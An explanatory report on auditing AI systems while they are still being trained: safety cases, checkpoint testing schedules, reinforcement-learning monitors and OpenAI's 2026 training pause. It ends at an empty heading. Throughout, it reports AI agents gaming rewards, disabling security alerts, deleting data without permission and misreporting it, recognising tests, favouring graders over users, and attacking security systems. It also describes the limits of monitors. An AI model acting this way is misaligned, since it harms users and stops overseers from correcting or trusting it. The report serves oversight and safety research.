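# Auditing AI systems during development: methods, guarantees and limits for systems that change over time

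## How an AI model changes, and why that matters for an audit

A large AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the network, not by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with examples or scores and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next outputs closer to the target. Any further training changes the weights again and may change the model's behaviour.

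Auditing a model during development means examining it while it is still changing. The results describe the weights that existed on the day of the test. The people who rely on those results mostly care about a later version, used inside a product with instructions and tools that may differ from those in the test.

### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect data and clean it, removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful material. They then pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of a text. The resulting base model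 has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers or records of well-executed coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards some outputs and penalises others. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so testing is part of making the model well before anyone considers a release.

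Reinforcement learning deserves particular attention from auditors because the model learns whatever the score rewards, which is not always what the developer intended. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. The training process for its coding model, Composer, at first discarded any attempt in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer therefore learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring and changed the scoring. If an auditor had tested Composer before these habits developed, even an accurate test would have missed them.

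Developers turn a trained model into a product by building a system around it: an interface, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, tools, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

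The company's own staff may use the system before the public does, or instead of the public. This internal use carries risks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an agent working internally had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. A developer may also restrict a release. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and used it with a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. After a release, developers continue to fine-tune the model, connect it to new databases and fix problems that users report.

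Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a fairly typical use of them. The company evaluates several checkpoints during training and bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The published results come mostly from the final checkpoint, so outside readers learn little about how the model changed during training.

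Checkpoints are only part of the record. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list many other things that a company could open to auditors. Sorted by stage, the main ones look roughly like this:

| Stage | What the developer can save | What an auditor could examine |
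|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Datasets, filtering rules, records of sources | Which topics the filters exclude, and how much hazardous material got past them |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints, logs of training runs and computing use | How capabilities grow between checkpoints; signs of undeclared runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The chosen examples, checkpoints from before and after | What the examples teach, and what differs between the two checkpoints |
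| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, records of attempts, checkpoints | Loopholes in the scoring; misconduct that appears partway through a run |
| Internal use | System prompt, tool permissions, activity logs, incident reports | Behaviour on real work, and how staff responded to incidents |
| Release | Final checkpoint, safeguards, settings, internal test reports | Whether the released system matches the tested one |
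| Later updates | Version history, records of changes, user complaints | What has changed since the last examination |

### Claims, evidence and access

Suppose a company is building a coding agent, a language model that has access to a code repository and a command line and works with little supervision on jobs such as fixing bugs. Because it can run commands, it can delete a database or overwrite a developer's work. The company wants to state that the agent takes a destructive action without permission on at most 1 in 1,000 tasks.

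The company and its figure are invented, but developers do test for this kind of harm. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model in realistic browsing and office settings for potentially destructive actions, including data loss and excessive access.

The company's statement is a **safety claim**, a claim that a named system, in a named use, stays within a stated level of risk. If the company gives the agent a set of test tasks and counts the destructive actions, it is performing an **evaluation**, a measurement of what a model can do or tends to do on a defined set of tasks. To establish the claim from this count, someone also has to argue that the test tasks resemble the customers' tasks, that the counting was reliable, and that the agent on sale is the same one the company tested. Such a structured argument, together with its evidence, is a **safety case**.

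An **audit** examines the system against a stated claim or standard, using evaluations and other evidence such as logs and interviews. A company can audit itself in this sense. But for the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues want independent outsiders with deep access to non-public information to examine both the models and the company's practices. They do not consider an internal audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own.

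How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. With **black-box access**, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With **white-box access**, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the network's internal activity, and can usually retrain the model experimentally. A black-box auditor could give the coding agent thousands of tasks and count what goes wrong. A white-box auditor could also check the network's internal activity for signs that it represents a command as destructive before running it, or fine-tune a copy to see how easily training brings out the bad behaviour.

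Charnock and colleagues place "grey-box" access between black-box and white-box access. It gives the auditor a partial view of the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues count access to earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions as black-box if the auditor can only query them. A black-box audit can therefore still be fairly thorough if the company offers these versions.

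*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors also need white-box access and what it calls outside-the-box access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. However, one argument in the first paper is now weaker. It treats the results of black-box queries as faithful to how a system would behave in practice, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

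### The assumption behind most testing

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the sequence on which most testing relies: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains the model and then fixes its weights. Evaluators test the frozen model, and the same model then goes to users. Because the tested and deployed models are identical, the results remain valid until the next update, when the evaluators start again.

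This arrangement is sensible and fits many commercial models reasonably well, since an ordinary conversation with a user does not change their weights. But it can fail before the model is released. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during that time, so that the version on the market differs too much from the one the evaluators received. Shorter tests leave less time for such changes, but they are also shallower. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

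Auditors also don't routinely check that the two versions match. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and introduce this check at the second. They say the best current audits reach only the first level, at which auditors largely take the company's statements at face value.

After the test, the model can change in several ways, most obviously through more training. The company behind the coding agent might train the tested checkpoint for another month with reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of already capable models, notes that evaluators then have to establish what changed from the starting checkpoint, as well as what the final model can do.

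People other than the developer can also fine-tune a model. Some providers let customers do this through an online service, and anyone can do it if the model's weights are public. A bank might train the coding agent on its own repositories. The bank's copy would then have weights that the original audit didn't cover, even though the developer had changed nothing.

An AI system can change even when its weights stay the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the surrounding product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It had also introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which left the agent with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The third change was a line in the system prompt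 that limited the length of the model's messages.

Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first. The system prompt line about brevity had passed several weeks of internal testing. The company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set and removed lines from the prompt one by one. These were failures of quality rather than safety, but if one sentence about brevity can make an agent worse at coding, a similar sentence could plausibly make it less inclined to stop and ask before it deletes something.

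A developer can also replace a model without changing its name. Cursor collects users' reactions to Composer, turns them into rewards, trains the model on them, checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions and deploys it, as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it is in service, but that may be only a few hours, so a user who opens the product in the morning and again in the evening may be using two different models.

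A product may also pass some requests to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that a broad range of biological questions sent to Claude Fable 5 went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Two products can also have identical weights but different safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A product name is therefore a poor way to identify what an auditor tested. The audit record needs to include the exact checkpoint and the instructions, tools and safeguards around it.

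Finally, some systems learn during use, either by changing their weights or by storing feedback while the weights stay fixed, as the agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) do.

### Three questions to ask of any finding

Suppose the auditor of the coding agent reports that the rate of unauthorised destructive actions on the test tasks was below 1 in 1,000. Before relying on this result, the company's customers need answers to three separate questions.

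An audit's finding may be wrong about the tested checkpoint, even if the weights never change again. The auditor may have run too few tasks to measure a rare event, or the agent may misbehave only on an unusual input that the test did not include.

Test results may not hold in real use, because test repositories are tidier than real ones and real users give vaguer instructions. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

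Tests can also underestimate how well a model behaves in production. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two agents, but less helpful to someone who needs the actual rate to be below 1 in 1,000, because a test can rank models correctly and still get the rate wrong.

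Audit evidence gathered before a change usually still has some value afterwards, since a new version tends to share much with its predecessor, but how much depends on the change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Work on one of these questions may do little to answer the others. If the auditor runs ten times as many test tasks, the company gets a much better estimate for the tested checkpoint but still has no measurement of the one that replaces it next month.

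## Writing the safety claim and the case for it

An auditor cannot test the statement "the model is safe", because it does not specify the model, the harm or how much harm is acceptable. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want developers of the most capable general-purpose models to specify all three first. A safety case's scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, and its objectives set a limit on risk. In their sample case, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches 1 in 10 million per year.

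### A claim that someone can check

The company behind the coding agent could write its claim like this:

> Checkpoint 40 of the coding agent, running with version 12 of the system prompt and version 5 of the tools, takes a destructive action without permission on at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables code, data or infrastructure. The agent has permission only if the user asked for that result or confirmed it after seeing what would be lost. The claim covers business customers who use the agent to fix bugs and add features. The company has 95% confidence in it for three months from release or until the checkpoint, prompt or tools change, whichever comes first.

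The definition of permission needs the most care. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes how an investor building software with Replit's coding agent wrote his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. In another case, Amazon's engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding, and it deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Huang points out that users authorise tasks, whereas permission systems approve individual commands. An agent could get approval for each of 47 commands and still produce a result that the user never agreed to. That task would pass if the company judged permission by command. The claim above judges it by result, which is harder to grade but closer to what customers care about.

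A company that states a rate per task should also state how many tasks it expects. If customers give the agent a million tasks in three months, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 1,000 destructive actions. Unlike a limit per task, the example limit from Buhl and colleagues applies to the whole system per year, so it becomes harder to meet as use grows.

The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, test results as good as the company's would occur at most 5% of the time. It accounts only for chance in the sampling of test tasks.

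The three-month limit comes from a trial safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). In it, a fictional firm called RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The claim covers the model together with the firm's own software and permissions. If the firm moves to a newer Gemini model, the agent is no longer allowed to add code to the product until someone revalidates the case. Even three months may be too long, because the agent's capabilities may grow within that period and harmful code may already be in robots the firm has shipped.

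The company also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the trade-off. If the boundary is too narrow, the argument leaves out some risks, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things outside its control. Barrett and colleagues could not make the case for RobotCorp's agent as they first framed it. They widened the system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings, and added controls there. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical one, whether to invest in more controls and evidence. A company may likewise find that it is not ready to make its claim, which is a good reason to write the claim early.

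### How a safety case supports the claim

Suppose the agent took one unauthorised destructive action in 5,000 test tasks. That is just enough for 95% confidence that its rate on tasks of this kind is below 1 in 1,000. The safety case has to extend this result to customers' tasks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, which are true-or-false statements, evidence, such as test results, and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports a claim. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones. The coding agent's case might contain these:

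| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays below 1 in 1,000 on tasks like those in the test | One failure in 5,000 tasks | Failures may cluster in a type of task with few tests |
| The test tasks resemble customers' tasks | Comparison with a sample of customers' jobs | Customers give vaguer instructions |
| The graders caught the destructive actions | Experts re-graded 300 task records | Some damage appears only days later |
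| The agent behaves the same way in tests and in use | Comparison with records of internal use | The agent may recognise a test |
| Customers receive the system that the company tested | Matching identifiers for weights, prompt and tools | A customer may add tools |

The argument is that if all five sub-claims are true, the rate for customers is also at most 1 in 1,000. If any of them is false, the conclusion loses its support, however good the other evidence is. If each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. The company therefore cannot apply the 95% confidence from its test count to a claim about customers.

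Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Readers of such a case can check the test scores, but not the reasons for treating those scores as enough to establish the claim.

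Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column **defeaters**. The people who write the case can answer a defeater with new evidence, address it by changing the system, or record it as a remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues found gaps in RobotCorp's case by comparing it with work on human insiders. The case did not cover the possibility that the agent might influence employees or help another malicious actor reach the firm's data.

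They also ask for a list of the simplifications in a case, with reasons why each is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. One obvious simplification in the coding agent's claim is that it counts deleting a test file and deleting a customer database as one destructive action each.

### Inability, safeguards and disposition

Test counts show what the agent did, but they aren't a reason to expect it to keep behaving that way. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is disposed not to cause it. Each of these arguments fails under different updates.

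An **inability argument** lists the capabilities that a model would need to cause a harm and presents evidence that the model lacks them. Buhl and colleagues use this argument in their sketch for current systems. It can work for showing that a model couldn't help design a weapon, but not for showing that the coding agent is safe, because the agent must be able to delete files to do its job. Any gain in ability can break the argument, whether from more training, better prompting or a new tool. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some additional training, and requires a new safety case once the system exceeds that margin. The sketch therefore depends on a forecast of how quickly the model will improve.

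Developers can also mistake a safeguards argument for an inability argument. Google DeepMind published a case that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, could not lead to severe harm inside Google. Barrett and colleagues argue that this was a safeguards argument because it assumed Google's own oversight. A customer who buys the model does not get that oversight. They also interpret "severe harm" in that case as harm of more than $1 billion, far more than many customers would accept.

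A **safeguards argument** claims that even if the model tries something harmful, the system around it would prevent the harm. For example, the coding agent might work on a copy of the repository and need a person to confirm every deletion. This argument can fail without any change to the weights, for example if a customer turns off the confirmations or an engineer connects the agent to a live database. A more capable checkpoint can also break it by finding a way around the safeguards that the old one never tried. Huang's examples are also a problem for safeguards that approve one command at a time, because each command can look reasonable even when the combined result is disastrous.

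A **disposition argument** claims that the agent could delete the database and nothing would stop it, but that it reliably asks first. Any change to the weights or the system prompt can make this claim false. For example, a disposition argument written for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about its direct successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the newer model's release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The newer model was less honest about its actions and would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission.

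A claim about a model's disposition needs several kinds of evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims it will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. After another training run, Apollo would have to examine the new rewards and repeat the tests, and the existing records of internal use would cover only the old weights. Researchers have sketched disposition arguments, including one that relies on training models through debate, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that shows a model is safe in any setting based on its alignment alone.

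In practice, a company will probably combine arguments. Suppose the coding agent attempts an unauthorised destructive action on 1 in 100 tasks, and the confirmation step catches 9 in 10 attempts. The agent then completes such an action on 1 in 1,000 tasks. Now suppose a new checkpoint makes half as many attempts, but they look more routine, so the confirmation step catches only half of them. The rate rises to 1 in 400. The claim is now false, even though the agent makes fewer attempts and the confirmation step has not changed. The company would have to measure again how many of the new agent's attempts the confirmation step catches.

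### Keeping a case up to date

In older industries, once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, its safety case stays largely stable until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues explain that this does not work well for AI, partly because many companies build products on another firm's model, and that firm may update it without notice.

Cârlan and colleagues proposed **dynamic safety cases** in 2024 to deal with such changes. These tie individual claims to measurable indicators, so that a change in an indicator shows which part of the argument needs review. The company could, for example, track the share of customers' tasks that involve moving a database. If that share rises from 2% to 20% and the test set contained few such tasks, the sub-claim that the test resembles real work needs review, and so does the main claim. The evidence about the graders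 may still be good. A new checkpoint would require review of more of the case, because the failure count and the comparison between tests and real use describe the old weights.

Setting aside legal rules on modified systems, RobotCorp's policy of revalidating after any change of model is simpler and safer. But a company that deploys a new checkpoint every few hours, as Cursor sometimes does, could hardly follow it. Indicators allow a narrower review if they measure the right things, but they will not detect a hidden behaviour that has not yet appeared in the data.

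It is unclear whether any developer has used a dynamic safety case for a frontier model. Lee and colleagues build the idea into their templates, but they apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, which is very different from a general-purpose model that its developer keeps retraining.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the safety case from the release decision to training, when a model can learn bad habits from its rewards.

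According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the training team has to document its automated and manual reviews of the training data and its adjustments to the graders. The team should use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that a model could cheat on, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that progress should stop if test recognition crosses set thresholds. Automated graders should also not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade human or automated monitoring. The documentation must also cover containment of the model and live monitoring of its actions.

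According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, and remove the effects if necessary. This requirement is particularly useful for later audits because a flaw could otherwise pass to a new model through its training data, even if the two models share no weights.

After the team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses and independently assesses the risk, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Bu reports that the leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and that auditors should get enough access to verify the contents. If someone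 finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all related runs.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) fills part of this gap. By then, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

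The named vetoes all belong to senior managers. Mowshowitz would ideally extend them to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if something prevented it. This matters for the coding agent, because a blocked deletion does no damage but is still evidence against the claim that the agent is disposed to ask first.

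### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that research on AI safety cases has borrowed the name from safety engineering but too little of the method. In established practice, a safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards, eliminate the ones they can, reduce the others, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and argue that tests found nothing too dangerous. The researchers contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the case.

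They also object to cases that consider only catastrophes, asking whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. A case with that threshold would ignore nearly everything that worries the coding agent's customers. Starting from a list of hazards would correct this, but Mowshowitz reasonably worries about relying on lists, because they leave out failures nobody has thought of.

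OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism by requiring a safety case during training and a written dissent. But Feakins and colleagues object to splitting development into components that each have their own safety case, and a separate case for reinforcement learning comes close to that. A problem in the pretraining data may matter only after reinforcement learning has made the model better at acting on it.

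OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is the obvious reply to the York paper, though OpenAI was not responding to it directly. The difficulty is a fair defence of uncertain estimates and incomplete arguments, but a much weaker excuse for omitting a hazard log or failing to record who accepted a risk, because keeping those records doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

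Long, a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. He argues that applying these engineering methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, so it isn't clear how to use the methods or whether they work. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and note that the field lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

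There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work elsewhere, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners consider them effective. The RobotCorp exercise modestly supports trying them anyway. The engineers were able to apply the method to a coding agent, and it led them to postpone the deployment decision, but the exercise was done on paper, for a firm with no deadline or competitors.

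## Testing checkpoints while the model is being trained

A developer that tests only the finished model learns about problems when they are hardest to fix, and perhaps after its own staff have used the model for weeks. But a thorough evaluation can take weeks, so running one on every checkpoint isn't practical. Developers have to choose which checkpoints to test and how deeply.

### When to test

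A developer can test a model each time the computation used to train it has grown by a set factor. Capabilities tend to grow with computation, and the tests can be planned before the run starts. Companies often measure **effective compute**, which also accounts for better algorithms. If a run uses twice as much computation as the last one, and a new algorithm needs half as much computation to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

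Scheduling tests by the amount of computation used works less well after pretraining, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. Companies therefore also test by date or at the end of each training stage. Some run a quick automatic test more often and start a full evaluation only when the score passes a warning level.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies address the timing of tests, but only a few set an interval. These were some of the commitments as of December 2025:

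| Company | What starts an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner if performance grows sixfold |
| Microsoft | Set points during pretraining, after it and before release, and at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | A model's first release, then any meaningful new capability or material gain in performance |
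| Amazon | Training, release and major updates, with no fixed interval |
| OpenAI | A release or major internal agent that could plausibly reach a new risk threshold |
| Magic | A score above 50% on a coding benchmark at the end of a training run |

Google DeepMind may run its capability tests after a pretraining or post-training run, on several candidates for the same version. OpenAI's list mostly covers deployments, but the company also promises to pick a checkpoint during development if its forecasts point to a severe risk before release. The European Union's code of practice lets companies choose the trigger points for lighter tests, but requires an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

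Anthropic counted fine-tuning progress in months because it could not measure the effect directly. But the amount of progress made in a month can vary. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, six months allows about as much change as a year used to.

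It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a warning threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that covered the risk of its models automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could not be sure even with extensive non-public data, which is a good reason to set such thresholds well below the level that matters.

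Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared warning measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's dataset, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91. The company saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and expects more at around 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

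Perplexity would suit pretraining because a developer can calculate it for any checkpoint with little compute. But companies use different datasets, so their scores may not be comparable. Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so perplexity could miss much of what reinforcement learning adds.

### Leaving room for later gains

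A test can easily underestimate what a model can do. The model may refuse a request it could carry out, or fail because the testers wrote a poor prompt or gave it the wrong tools. Evaluators try to prevent this through **elicitation**, working to get the model's best performance. They may use a helpful-only version, train it on similar tasks, give it better tools or let it reason for longer. Someone will probably still find a better method later, so OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

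A developer needs a safety margin for these later gains and for whatever the model learns before the next test. Suppose the coding agent's safety case relies on its confirmation step for deletions. The company decides that this step is no longer good enough if the agent gets around it on 20% of test tasks when instructed to do so. The company runs 400 of these tasks every four weeks. Checkpoint 32 succeeds on 7% of them and checkpoint 36 on 10%.

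A score of 10% may look comfortably low, but the company has to allow for three things:

- **Chance.** With 400 tasks, the true rate could easily be 2.5 percentage points higher than the score.
- **Better elicitation.** When engineers spent a month improving the prompts and tools for an older checkpoint, its score rose by 4 points.
- **Further training.** The score rose by 3 points between the last two tests. The company doubles this to 6 in case progress speeds up.

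The warning level is therefore 20 − 2.5 − 4 − 6 = 7.5%. Checkpoint 32 was just below it and checkpoint 36 is above it, so the company has to act now even though the agent is only halfway to the threshold. The company could improve the confirmation step straight away. It could also test every two weeks, which halves the allowance for further training and raises the warning level to 10.5%. Checkpoint 36 would then be only half a point below the warning level, so more frequent testing would probably delay the need for other action by just one interval.

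The calculation assumes fairly steady growth, but a score may stay low for months and then climb steeply once the model learns a skill that many of the tasks need. A careful company would base its allowance on the steepest climb it has seen in similar tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early warning level of this kind for cyberattacks, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

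A test can also become less informative over time. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A company that replaces a test cannot directly compare new scores with old ones unless it also runs an older checkpoint on the new test.

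### What developers watch during reinforcement learning

Developers run capability tests only occasionally, but reinforcement learning continuously produces evidence about behaviour, because every attempt at a task leaves a record. Developers can use automated monitors to check these records and flag misconduct. OpenAI tracks the flags across training steps (the successive adjustments to the model's weights) and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

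Suppose monitors flag unauthorised deletions in 2 of every 10,000 attempts by the coding agent at step 1,000, and in 15 of every 10,000 at step 3,000. Investigators read the flagged attempts and find that the agent deletes old logs to free up disk space, which lets it finish more tasks and earn more reward. The company could penalise those deletions and restart from the checkpoint at step 1,000. If investigators instead find that the rate rose only because the later tasks involved more databases, the company might reasonably continue training. If nobody can explain the rise, it should pause.

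A fall in flags is harder to interpret, because the agent may have stopped deleting things or may have learned to do it in ways the monitors miss. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements depend on which tasks the models happen to face and which failures its monitors can detect. The coding company could reduce the effect of varying tasks by giving every tenth checkpoint the same set. To catch failures the monitors miss, people would have to read a random sample of attempts that no monitor had flagged.

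Developers also look for reward exploitation, such as the broken tool calls that Composer learned to make. One sign is a growing gap between the score used in training and a stricter check. For example, if the share of the agent's bug fixes that pass the automatic tests rises from 60% to 80%, but experts who read the code find that the share of real fixes has stayed at 58%, the agent has mostly been learning how to pass the tests.

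Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), based on joint work with OpenAI, suggests that models can learn more than individual tricks. It reports that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A test of the final checkpoint might reveal this preference, but only a series of checkpoints can show when it began and which rewards might have encouraged it. Developers also track evaluation awareness, because other measurements are harder to trust when a model recognises tests more often.

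### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI let each workload resume only after checking that it was safe.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run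 on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had been applying its strictest controls for several weeks, based on preliminary evidence. If it had waited for a firm answer, much of the training would have happened under weaker controls.

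In the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This could be fast enough to stop a long cyberattack, but not to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

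A break-in and a capability assessment prompted this pause. OpenAI did not attribute it to a rise in flagged behaviour during training. Its accounts give no flag rate that would stop a run, so outsiders can't tell whether a research team under pressure could explain away bad figures.

OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced a failure it already knew about, but weaker evidence about other failures, because the company had focused its training on respect for security restrictions.

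### The early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4

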